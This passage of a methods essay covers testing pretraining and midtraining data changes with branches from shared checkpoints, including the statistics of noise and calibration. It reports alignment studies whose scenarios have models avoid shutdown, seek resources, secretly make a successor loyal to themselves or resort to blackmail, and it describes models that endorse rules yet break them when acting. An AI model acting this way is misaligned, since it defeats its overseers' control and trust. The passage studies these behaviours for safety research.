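| 75% | 3.2 | 1.5 |

A's effect hardly changes across the branch points, but B's falls by 3.1 points from the first to the last, more than four times the standard error of that difference (about 0.7). A team that tested only at 75% would prefer A for every purpose. With all three results, A is still the better choice for midtraining, but B looks better for the main part of pretraining and is worth testing for longer there. B's lead at 25% is only about two standard errors, so the team should repeat those branches before relying on it.

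If a team can test only two branch points, they should be far apart, and one should be where the team plans to use the new data. It is also worth testing two proportions of new data at the later point. If Liu and colleagues had tried only 80% code at 105B tokens, they might have concluded that adding code late was harmful, when the problem was the high proportion of code.

These branches show how the effect changes with the model's stage of training, but they all end soon after the new data, so they can't show how much of the effect would fade. To measure that, the team needs longer branches that all start and finish at the same steps. One has the new data in its first third, another in its middle third and another in its last third, and all three are compared with a single control. If the effect is much larger when the data come last, a short branch is partly measuring recency, and a full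 run with the data spread throughout will probably show a smaller effect per token.

If the data has a stable effect across branch points from 25% to 75% of the way through training, it is more plausible that it would have the same effect from the beginning. This doesn't establish that it would, because models change fastest in the first few per cent of training, before any of these branch points.

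## Testing alignment training from a shared checkpoint

A branch that tests alignment training must go through post-training before the measurement that matters, and developers design post-training to change the behaviour under study. The best evidence on whether a late branch still produces the right result comes from Tice and colleagues, who compared adding the same kind of documents throughout training, only in midtraining, and in a short continuation at the end.

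### One intervention at three points in training

Their evaluation has 4,174 short scenarios in which the model, as an AI assistant, chooses between two actions. One action is acceptable and the other would help an AI with bad goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to itself. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight prompt formats. The formats include both orders of the options because small models often favour an option for its position.

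Tice and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 of these questions, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI acts well in the positive documents and badly in the negative ones. The other 1,503 questions have no matching documents, so they test whether the effect generalises.

The documents went into 6.9B-parameter models on three schedules:

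- throughout training, with 5B tokens in pretraining and 500M in midtraining, about 1% of each stage;
- in midtraining only, with 500M tokens, starting from the baseline's own pretraining checkpoint;
- in a continuation of 1B tokens after midtraining, half of it synthetic documents and half replay data.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of two passes over 2.15 million example conversations and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows misalignment rates as percentages. The system prompt in the fourth column describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

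| Model | Base model | Post-trained | Post-trained, with system prompt | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| Positive, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| Positive, continuation | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| Negative, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 | 19.0 |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
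| Negative, continuation | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| AI-related text filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 | 24.6 |

In the base models, inserting the synthetic data later always had the larger effect, in both directions, even though the late runs used less than a tenth of the data. A recency effect would produce this pattern. Post-training changed the ranking of the models and, in one case, reversed the effect.

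### How close the late runs came with positive documents

After post-training, the model trained with positive documents throughout was 21.7 points below the baseline, and the continuation was 19.7 points below it. With the system prompt, the two effects were nearly identical, at 24.2 and 24.1 points. A team that had run only the continuation would have reached the same conclusion with a small fraction of the compute.

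The midtraining branch had a smaller effect than the full run. The effect was 10.7 points without a system prompt, about half that of the full run, and 19.7 points with one. Tice and colleagues write that midtraining captures most of the benefit, which is true with the system prompt but not really without it.

The large difference between the two late runs is surprising, because they used the same 500M-token set of documents. The learning rate doesn't explain it, since both stages started from the same peak and followed a cosine down to zero, so the documents were trained on at the same average rate. The runs differed in how concentrated the documents were and what came after them. The documents made up 1% of the text over about 12,000 steps in midtraining, and half of the text over about 240 steps in the continuation, which was followed only by post-training.

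The close match between the continuation and the full run therefore seems partly due to luck. Before post-training, the continuation overstated the full-run effect by 8.3 points. Post-training then raised its misalignment rate by 14.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the full run, which brought the two close together. Longer or shorter post-training might have left a wider gap. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concern harmful requests from users, and the synthetic documents, which concern deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

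The continuation also lacks a proper control. Its learning rate had reached zero at the end of midtraining and then went back up for another billion tokens, while the baseline stopped there. A control continued on replay data alone would have taken about 36 GPU hours, plus post-training. The raised learning rate and extra tokens are unlikely to account for a 20-point effect, but without the control, the 2-point gap between the continuation and the full run is hard to interpret.

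The late runs may also understate how much alignment training reduces general ability. The average over seven benchmarks was 49% for the baseline, 47% for both late runs and 45% for the full run. However, the full run used a different data order from the baseline, and each condition was run only once, so it is unclear how much of its larger drop is due to chance.

### Negative documents and the wrong sign

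With negative documents, the late branches gave an effect with the wrong sign. After post-training, the model that had the documents throughout training was 8.0 points less misaligned than the baseline, while the midtraining branch was 9.7 points more misaligned and the continuation was 10.8 points more misaligned. In the notation used earlier, $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ is −8.0 and $\Delta_{\text{branch}}$ is +9.7 or +10.8, so the error $\varepsilon$ is about 18 or 19 points, more than twice the size of the effect the branch was supposed to estimate.

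The lasting increases that Tice and colleagues report are thus confined to the midtraining and continuation runs. The pattern holds under all four system-prompt conditions they tried and on the held-out questions, so it isn't an artifact of the wording. But all these comparisons use the same few models, with one seed per training condition, so the pattern could still be an artifact of particular training runs. The published standard errors cover only the variation between prompt formats.

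Part of the reversal happened before post-training. In the full run, the misalignment rate fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of negative documents was the same as before. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in the set-up to explain this. They cite Li and colleagues (2025) to explain the fall during post-training. That work suggests that a model with more early exposure to bad behaviour represents it more clearly, so later training can suppress the behaviour more easily.

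This may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because the runs differed in both the quantity of negative documents and when the model saw them. The full run had 5.5B tokens of negative documents and the late runs had 500M. Perhaps early exposure makes the difference, or perhaps any model that has read enough about misbehaving AI systems becomes easier to correct. A midtraining branch with 5B tokens of negative documents would test the effect of quantity alone. At the rates used earlier, it would take around 2,000 GPU hours, a tenth of a from-scratch run. Testing timing alone, by spreading 500M tokens over all of training, would take the full 20,000 GPU hours.

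The result bears on whether to include stories about rogue AI systems in pretraining data. The late tests suggest that such text does lasting harm, while the only full run with added negative documents suggests that post-training more than undoes it. Removing natural text about AI, as in the filtered model, also lowered the rate slightly. These results don't contradict each other, because natural text and synthetic documents differ, but they show that one can't infer the effect of removing text from the effect of adding it.

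### Why filtering needs its own trunk

The filtered model had to start from random weights because most of the text its blocklist flagged was in the pretraining data, about 46.5B tokens compared with only 3.4B in the midtraining data. A midtraining branch from the ordinary trunk could have left out at most 7% of the flagged text, after the model had already trained on the other 93%. If such a branch showed no effect, that would be almost no evidence about the effect of filtering.

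In the from-scratch comparison, filtering did lower the base models' misalignment rate, from 44.7% to 30.9%, and from 39.6% to 21.7% on the held-out questions. After post-training, the difference shrank to about four or five percentage points. The effect can't be attributed purely to removing text about AI, because the blocklist was designed to miss nothing and so also removed a good deal of ordinary writing on software, biology and military affairs.

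The difficulty is even clearer in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the source of the unfiltered trunk. It filters data for a different purpose, to build safeguards into models with openly released weights, which anyone can train further. Filtering can keep such a model from learning chosen technical topics, so later training has no knowledge of them to restore. A branch that leaves those topics out of only the last tenth of training starts from a model already trained on them. It would measure how much the model forgets during that tenth, and forgotten or suppressed knowledge is often easy to recover.

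A branch can add what the trunk lacks, though, so a filtered trunk is worth training for a team with several questions to test. Tice and colleagues added positive documents late in training to both their filtered and unfiltered trunks. In the base models, combining filtering with positive documents did slightly better than positive documents alone in the midtraining branch (2.3% against 6.0%) and slightly worse in the continuation (2.8% against 0.9%). After post-training, filtering improved results by three or four points in both late branches and worsened them by two in the full run. With the same two trunks, a team could also run the opposite test by adding natural text about AI back into the filtered model late in training.

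### When to start adding safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety interventions began over a whole training run. They trained 1.7B-parameter models on 600B tokens, beginning with text that had passed a safety filter. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added example refusals and harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the dangers. A fourth model saw only safe text to the end. In one version, they also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. When the model generates an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam can then drop any draft after which the model assigns a high probability to the tag coming next.

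The best starting point depended on how the model produced its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After harmless fine-tuning on maths problems, a start at about 20% did best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best, presumably because the model had more training in associating the tag with harmful text. The base model that never saw the safety data was the least safe under ordinary sampling, another sign that removing harmful text and teaching a model about it are different interventions.

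The dose varies here as well, since a later start leaves fewer tokens of safety data. Sam and colleagues answer that safety didn't rise steadily with the number of these tokens, so quantity alone can't explain the results. This is a fair reply, but there may be a best amount of safety data as well as a best time to introduce it. Their late-start runs also train on filtered text first, so they don't show what would happen in a branch from an ordinary trunk trained on the harmful pages in their original form.

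Three of the four models begin with the same training, so a team could train the safe-only model to the end and fork the 20% and 60% versions from its checkpoints. Including the separate model that starts at 0%, this would take 1,920B tokens instead of 2,400B. The saving is modest because testing changes early in training leaves less of each run to share.

### Two models with the same score can forget differently

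Neither of these studies compares early and late exposure to the same amount of new data. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, though with music and chemistry texts rather than alignment data. They pretrained 135M-parameter models on about 10B tokens of web text, trained them on a small music corpus, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry to see how much the models forgot. For some models, the pretraining data also included part of the music corpus.

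In one experiment, every model trained on a music corpus until it stopped improving. The loss on music was then nearly the same whether or not the model had seen the corpus earlier. After the last stage, fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early exposure had kept more of what they had learned from the music corpus, a benefit that an evaluation before that stage would not have shown.

In another experiment, each model saw the corpus exactly once, split between pretraining and the later stage. Moving more of it into pretraining made the loss on music worse at first but better after the chemistry fine-tuning. Since every model saw the same amount of the corpus, the improvement can't come from seeing more of it. Feng and colleagues say that retention improved consistently as the pretraining share rose, but also that the best split lies between the two extremes, so it isn't clear how much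 of the corpus a developer should move into pretraining.

They explain the result with a two-layer linear network. In a simplified version, the network represents each feature of the data as a product of two weights, $ab$, and training pulls that product towards a target $\beta$:

$$L=\tfrac12(ab-\beta)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=(ab-\beta)\,b,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=(ab-\beta)\,a.$$

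If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, and the feature stays absent no matter how long training continues. A model pretrained without the music corpus has no features used only for music. It can learn the subject only by changing features that it also uses for other text, and later fine-tuning reverses those changes. If a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining data is music, the feature has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$. When $\alpha\beta$ is large enough, the network learns the feature early, and fine-tuning on text without music does not change it.

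Real networks don't start with weights of exactly zero, so a late branch can surely form some new features. The argument could still explain why a late branch and a full run might behave alike when tested but diverge afterwards. Feng and colleagues found a similar advantage at 1B parameters and with instruction data instead of music, but they measured only loss and allowed at most one early pass over the corpus.

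### How little later training it takes to undo midtraining

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a late intervention fails. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns ships to trade routes. One set of midtraining documents describes dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter, and another describes dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. A control branch was trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. All branches then went through instruction tuning, followed by training on 8,192 examples of the dispatching task in which both motives lead to the same choice.

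The midtraining determined which motive the model learned from these ambiguous examples. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110B parameters, followed the charter in 90% of test cases after midtraining on 190M tokens of charter documents, and chose the profitable option in 92% after midtraining on the same amount of profit documents. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell from 92% to 46%. The paper gives two figures for the size of the replaced examples, 45,000 and 80,000 tokens.

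In conversation, the two charter models answered questions about the clauses equally well and endorsed them at about the same rate, even though one now mostly failed to follow them when working on tasks. A team that checks its alignment documents by asking the model about its values would have missed this damage.

The effect also carried over weakly to rules that post-training didn't demonstrate. When the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the seven clauses, charter midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27B version of Google's Gemma 3. The gain was smaller when the midtraining documents only described those two clauses, without demonstrating them. In a 4B model, midtraining had no effect on behaviour at any dose up to 50M tokens, so a test on a small model would have missed the effect.

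The post-training method also mattered. In a Gemma 4 model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned the dispatching task from supervised examples, but by only 8 points when it learned the task through reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

These results show only branch effects, since nobody trained a model from scratch on the charter. If early exposure makes a behaviour more durable, a model trained on the charter from the start might survive the 2% better. The only relevant comparison gave mixed results. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on another 730M tokens of harmless quizzes and Python code, the misalignment rates hardly changed. When they fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice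 instead, all four became broadly misaligned, and the model with positive documents throughout training had no consistent advantage.

The effect of a small set of alignment documents seems to fade even under harmless later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B models trained on about 3,000 synthetic documents scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals, compared with 40% for models trained on questions and answers. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the advantage was gone. The paper's list of contributions says that the effect survives later fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with its abstract. The documents came to about 5M tokens, a hundredth of the amount used in the late runs of Tice and colleagues, whose effects survived about 4B tokens of supervised post-training. The document models were also trained on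 27 times as many relevant tokens as the question-and-answer models, so the comparison between formats is uneven.

Midtraining can also prepare a model for bad data that a developer expects later. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a 120B base model that unsafe behaviour belongs to a special quarantine mode, named by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using a system prompt that placed it in that mode, and tested it without the prompt. Its misalignment rate averaged 17% across six broader tests, compared with 41% for a control that had the same system prompts but not the midtraining.

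That control is worth copying, because the wording of the prompt alone might have produced the effect. The comparison with inoculation prompting was even more useful. Inoculation prompting needs no midtraining and tells the model during fine-tuning to give dangerous advice. It reduced risky advice more than the midtraining method did and performed about as well on the broader tests. The midtraining method also did not work reliably in 30B and 550B models of the same family, so even a well-controlled branch effect at one model size may not hold at another.

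### Grafting the change onto a finished assistant

All of this makes post-training part of the experiment. To avoid repeating it for every change, Nutter and colleagues propose the grafting mentioned earlier, which adds the weight change learned on a base model, usually through a low-rank adapter, to a finished assistant. Write $\theta$ for the base model, $\Delta$ for the change that the documents make, and $U(\theta)$ for the change that post-training makes when it starts from $\theta$. Real midtraining and grafting then give

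$$\theta_{\text{real}}=\theta+\Delta+U(\theta+\Delta),\qquad \theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta+\Delta+U(\theta),$$

and the error is

$$\theta_{\text{real}}-\theta_{\text{graft}}=U(\theta+\Delta)-U(\theta).$$

Grafting is therefore exact if post-training makes the same change to the weights whatever the model has read beforehand.

Nutter and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B with documents meant to instil concern for animal welfare. They compared the graft with real midtraining followed by post-training, with a control that used replay text instead of the documents, and with the common shortcut of training the finished assistant directly on the documents. Expression is a judge's score for how strongly the answers show the trait, and decisiveness measures how firmly the model prefers one thing to another across many pairs.

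| Model | Expression | GSM8K | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 29 | 82 | 18 |
| Real midtraining | 46 | 92 | 16 |
| Graft | 72 | 65 | 14 |
| Direct training of the assistant | 66 | 3 | 11 |

The graft did much less damage than direct training, which almost destroyed the model's ability to solve maths problems. Both methods made the model too likely to treat made-up things as real. Compared with the control, belief in made-up companies and drugs rose by 5 points after real midtraining, about 20 after the graft and more than 30 after direct training.

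The graft was a poor estimate of the real effect, though. It raised expression by 43 points over the control, while real midtraining raised it by 17. Judging by the table, a team would have done no better with a graft than with direct training at estimating how much of the trait would survive its own post-training.

The same thing happened on a larger scale. Cho and colleagues (2026) had midtrained a 120B Nemotron model on documents based on a constitution, a written statement of the values an AI should hold, and released the checkpoints along with a control. Nutter and colleagues tested the post-trained versions in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail, sampling each model 400 times. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each model resorted to blackmail.

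| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 37 | 45 |
| Constitutional midtraining | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| Graft | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The midtrained model blackmailed somewhat less than the control, by 5.5 points after supervised fine-tuning (only about 1.6 standard errors) and by a clearer 12.5 points after reinforcement learning. The estimated effect from the graft is 36 to 45 points. Nutter and colleagues present this as a strength, since the graft keeps a benefit that post-training would erode, and it may well be one for a developer who is free to ship the grafted model. But a developer who uses the graft to predict what constitutional documents will do in midtraining will get an estimate several times too large, because the graft skips post-training, which weakens the effect.

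Grafting can also understate an effect. With chat-format examples of bad advice, 15% to 17% of the assistant's answers were broadly misaligned after direct training, but almost none were after grafting unless the team multiplied the weight change by 2.5 or 3. By construction, a graft also can't reveal an interaction between the documents and post-training, which seems to have occurred with the negative documents in the full run of Tice and colleagues.

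Grafting is useful for quick comparisons. In the 32B Olmo 3 family, one adapter trained before any post-training worked on every later checkpoint without reducing decisiveness, while adapters trained on post-trained checkpoints reduced it by 17 to 29 points on the final instruction-following model. A team can use grafts to discard documents that have no effect or damage the model, then test the remaining candidates with real post-training.

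### Measuring after post-training

Researchers should compare the changed branch with its control only after both have gone through the same post-training. Base-model scores can help explain a result, but they shouldn't decide it. In the positive runs of Tice and colleagues, the full run ranked last of the three schedules before post-training and first after it.

At the rates used earlier, post-training a 6.9B model on about 4B tokens of conversations takes about 145 GPU hours, and the preference stage took 30 more. Together, these stages add a tenth to the compute for a midtraining branch. They use five times as much compute as the 1B-token continuation, but the continuation and its post-training still take only about 210 GPU hours in total, or $420.

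The test's post-training should resemble the final model's as closely as the budget allows. If the final model will go through reinforcement learning, a test with supervised fine-tuning alone may overstate the effect, as it did in the Gemma 4 experiments. Searching the post-training data for examples that contradict the documents is also worthwhile, because 2% was enough to reverse the result for Baines and colleagues. If two branches score equally well, measuring them again after another round of harmless fine-tuning shows whether their results are equally durable.

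The tests should put the model in situations where it has to act on its values, including some that the training documents don't cover. Before post-training, the full run with negative documents scored 6.1 points above the baseline on questions with matching documents, but only half a point above it on held-out questions, which had none. A team that used only the matching questions would have mistaken a narrow effect for a general one.

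Comparisons between kinds of documents need the same care. Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of stories about virtuous AI characters in midtraining, but their scenario-based documents did much better. They suggest this is because much of the text in stories is about other characters, plot and scenery. However, they compared the sets on base models, with questions that resemble the scenario documents, so it may be worth testing the stories again after post-training.

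## Separating effects from noise and calibrating against full runs

If a branch trained on new data scores a point higher than its control, the difference may be due to chance. Repeating both branches can rule this out. Even a real gain may be specific to that trunk, and only branching from other trunks can test this. From-scratch runs are also needed, because the gain may not appear in a model trained on the new data from the start.

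### What a shared trunk cancels and what it hides

Write the score of a changed branch from trunk $k$ as

$$M=\ell_k+\delta_k+e,$$

where $\ell_k$ is the general level of that trunk, $\delta_k$ is the true effect of the change on it, and $e$ is the noise of a single branch. The control has the same $\ell_k$ and no $\delta_k$. Subtracting the control therefore removes the trunk's level, which makes small effects much easier to see.

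The benefit of comparing runs with the same starting point and data order can be large, as results from Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* suggest. They trained a 3B model with and without pre-pretraining, a brief stage of training on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. They used three random seeds, each of which fixed the initial weights and the data order. The models without pre-pretraining averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks, and pre-pretraining raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Comparing models from different seeds could have given a gain anywhere from 1.4 to 2.2 points. These were full runs rather than branches, but sharing a seed helps in the same way.

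Subtraction doesn't remove the variation in $\delta_k$, because the same data may help one trunk more than another. With $K$ trunks and $R$ repeats of both the changed branch and the control on each, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{K}+\frac{2\sigma_b^2}{KR}.$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the spread of the true effect across trunks, and $\sigma_b$ is the noise of one branch. The factor of two accounts for noise in both the changed branch and the control. More repeats shrink only the second term. The table uses $\sigma_t$ = 1 point and $\sigma_b$ = 0.8 points.

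| Trunks | Repeats per arm | Branches in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.75 |

Four trunks with one pair of branches each give a more precise estimate than one trunk with a hundred pairs. But with trunks of 500B tokens and branches of 10B, training eight branches takes 2,080B tokens in total on four trunks and only 580B on one, which is presumably why so many published comparisons use a single trunk.

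A team with only one trunk can't estimate $\sigma_t$. If it calculates a standard error from its four repeats alone, it will get 0.57 instead of 1.15. The smaller figure is right for a team choosing midtraining data for a model it has already pretrained, because that team cares only about that model. But it is about half the correct standard error for a claim about how the data affect language models in general.

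When $N$ changed branches share one control, an error in the control shifts all $N$ measured effects in the same direction, so every dataset may seem to help. The control therefore needs more repeats than any other branch. For a fixed total number of branches, the effects are measured most precisely when the control has about $\sqrt{N}$ times as many repeats as each dataset, or three times as many in a test of nine datasets.

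Picking the winner also inflates its score. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good datasets, with one branch each and $\sigma_b$ = 0.8. On average, the best will score about 1.5 points above the mean of the twenty by luck. To correct for this, the team can rerun the winner and the control with fresh seeds and report only the new difference.

### How much scores vary between seeds and checkpoints

Measurements of this noise are scarce, and most come from complete runs. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) trained 1B-parameter models from scratch on 25 datasets, three times each, with different initial weights and data orders. On most tasks, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points of accuracy for some datasets. With that much noise, reducing the standard error of the difference between two datasets to one point would take eight runs on each.

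PolyPythias has ten runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410M parameters. Training was mostly consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers. A researcher who has only one trunk can't tell whether that trunk is an outlier.

Branches from one trunk should vary less than complete runs because they share starting weights and early data. The three gains in the pre-pretraining study are consistent with this, with a standard deviation of only about 0.12 points. But three values estimate a standard deviation very poorly. If the gains are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.06 to 0.7 points.

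Scores also vary between checkpoints within a single run, by an amount that depends on the benchmark. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models with and without pre-pretraining in 12 settings (four data mixtures at three model sizes), all trained for 10,000 steps. They compared the models on the benchmark average and on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They calculated each difference twice, once from the final checkpoint and once as an average over six checkpoints from step 5,000 onwards.

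| Measure | Settings where the sign changed | Average gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 0 of 12 | 0.54 points |
| BLiMP | 6 of 12 | 1.50 points |

In one setting, BLiMP rose by 2.9 points at the final checkpoint but fell by 0.3 when averaged over six checkpoints. Longer runs were no steadier. One 3B model with pre-pretraining was 3.0 points ahead of its counterpart on BLiMP at 21B tokens and 15.5 points behind at 100B, although its benchmark average was higher than its counterpart's both times. A paper that reported only BLiMP at the final checkpoint could therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on when training stopped.

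Averaging over checkpoints is a precaution that takes little compute, but it can combine models from different stages of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate in these runs was constant until step 9,000 and then fell to a tenth of its peak, so the final checkpoint had gone through a cooldown and most of the others in the average had not. Some of the gap between the averaged estimate and the final-checkpoint estimate may therefore be a real difference between cooled and uncooled models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged only the checkpoints up to step 9,000, two of the 12 benchmark averages disagreed in sign with the final checkpoint. In an annealing run, where the learning rate changes at every step, averaging scores over the whole run would mix models in very different states. Repeating the branch and scoring only the final checkpoint of each repeat avoids this problem but takes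 more compute.

Comparisons also need several seeds, even when scores are averaged over several checkpoints of each run. With the 3B models, the averaged BLiMP score changed by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points in the three seeds. Scores on a test of recalling a list of nouns from earlier in the text improved in two seeds and fell slightly in the other.

The choice of benchmark matters as much as the number of repeats. Magnusson and colleagues describe a useful benchmark as one on which datasets differ by more than repeated runs do. If two datasets truly differ by $d$ points and each has one branch with noise $\sigma_b$, the better one wins with probability

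$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_b}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 1 point and noise of 0.8, the probability is 81%. With four repeats of each, it rises to 96%. A benchmark with half the noise achieves the same without any repeats, and a team can find one before it trains anything on new data, by running the control a few times and seeing which scores stay put.

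### Calibrating branches against full runs

Repeating the branch runs gives a more precise estimate of a branch effect, but a team can't tell from repeats how close that effect is to the full-run effect. To measure the difference, it has to test some changes in both branches and full runs, which is practical at a small scale. The team first trains a small model from scratch on the ordinary data and saves checkpoints. This run serves as the trunk, the control branch and the unchanged from-scratch run. For each change, the team then trains one branch from a late checkpoint and one complete model, using the same initial weights and data order as the trunk.

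Here is an invented example with six changes to the data. Effects are in percentage points.

| Change | Branch effect | Full-run effect | Branch rank | Full-run rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | −0.4 | −0.8 | 5 | 6 |
| F | −0.6 | −0.2 | 6 | 4 |

Sign agreement is the share of changes for which the branch correctly shows whether the change helps or hurts. Here it is five out of six, with D the exception. This is weak evidence, because six coin tosses would give at least five matches 11% of the time. With ten changes, at least nine matches would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so ten is a more sensible minimum.

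Rank correlation measures how well the branches put the changes in order. With $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of change $i$ and $n$ for the number of changes, Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 8}{6\times 35}\approx 0.77.$$

A team choosing between datasets may prefer to count how many pairs the branches put in the right order. The branches ordered 12 of the 15 possible pairs correctly, or 80%.

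The slope shows whether the branches get the size of the effect right. Fitting a straight line with the branch effect as $x$ and the full-run effect as $y$ gives

$$b=\frac{\sum(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2}=\frac{13.34}{10.02}\approx 1.33.$$

The full-run effects here are about a third larger than the branch effects, as one would expect if the branches had too little of the new data. A slope below 1 would mean that the branches overstate the effects, for instance because of recency. A team needs the slope to decide whether a gain is worth its cost, but not to pick the best dataset, because the branches can rank the datasets perfectly even when the slope is far from 1.

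With six data points, the slope is very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.26, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.1. For a new dataset with a branch effect of 2.5 points, the line predicts a full-run effect of 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 6.0. The team can be fairly confident that the dataset helps but still has little idea how much.

Noise in the branches also makes the fitted line less steep. If each change had one branch with $\sigma_b$ = 0.8, the noise variance would be 0.64, while the variance of the six branch effects is 2.0. About a third of the variation along the horizontal axis would be noise, and correcting for it would raise the estimated slope from 1.33 to about 2.0. With four repeats of each branch, the same correction would raise it only to about 1.45. A team that skips the repeats may conclude that its branches measure the size of the effect correctly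 when they understate it by half.

The calibration should include some changes that do nothing and some that do harm. If it tests only good datasets, the range of effects will be narrow and the correlation between branches and full runs will be weak, even if branches work well. The changes should also resemble those the team will later test with branches alone. A calibration on added datasets doesn't apply to removed ones, because the trunk has already trained on the data being removed. A calibration on maths data doesn't apply to alignment documents, for which late insertion gave the wrong sign in the negative runs of Tice and colleagues.

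At the speed Bordt and Pawelczyk report for a 1B model, a from-scratch run of 20B tokens takes about 270 H100 hours. Training the trunk and ten changed versions from scratch would take about 3,000 hours, and running the ten changes as branches over the last 10% of training would take another 270. The total would cost about $6,600 at the price used earlier, compared with $40,000 for a single from-scratch run of the 6.9B model. But the calibration is useful for the larger model only if the error behaves the same way at both sizes. Repeating part of the calibration at a second small size would partly check this. If the slope changes a good deal between 300M and 1B parameters, there is no reason to trust it at 7B.

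### A German corpus tested both ways

Published comparisons of this kind are rare. *KletterMix* contains one, though it was meant to show that a new dataset is good, not to calibrate a method. The dataset, also called KletterMix, is 725B tokens of German text that a language model translated from a well-regarded English training mixture. The paper compares it with GermanWeb, a filtered set of German web text.

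They first trained a 0.6B model from scratch on 12B tokens of each dataset. They then took a model partly trained on another German web corpus, FineWeb2-DE, and annealed it on each dataset. The figures are accuracies on German versions of four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GermanWeb, from scratch | KletterMix, from scratch | Difference | GermanWeb, annealed | KletterMix, annealed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
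| MMLU | 30.0 | 29.0 | −1.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 63.0 | 65.0 | +2.0 | 65.0 | 69.0 | +4.0 |
| HellaSwag | 31.2 | 34.4 | +3.2 | 32.2 | 34.2 | +2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 23.1 | 26.5 | +3.4 | 23.1 | 25.2 | +2.1 |
| Average | 36.8 | 38.7 | +1.9 | 37.6 | 39.4 | +1.8 |

KletterMix wins by nearly the same average margin with both methods, and the sign of the difference matches on all four benchmarks. Most of this agreement is weak evidence, though. PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, had only 100 questions here, so a lead of two points is two questions. Each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so if we treat the scores as independent, neither average lead reaches one standard error of the difference. The difference is clear with both methods only on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. It is 4.5 standard errors when training from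 scratch and 2.8 in the anneals.

On HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, the from-scratch difference was about 1.6 times the annealing difference, which is consistent with an anneal using less new data. On PIQA, the annealing difference was larger. The two averages match closely only because these discrepancies cancel out.

The team also trained a model from scratch on FineWeb2-DE alone, which averaged 38.3. Treating it as the control gives effects for both datasets:

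| Dataset | Branch effect | Full-run effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KletterMix | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| GermanWeb | −0.7 | −1.5 | +0.8 |

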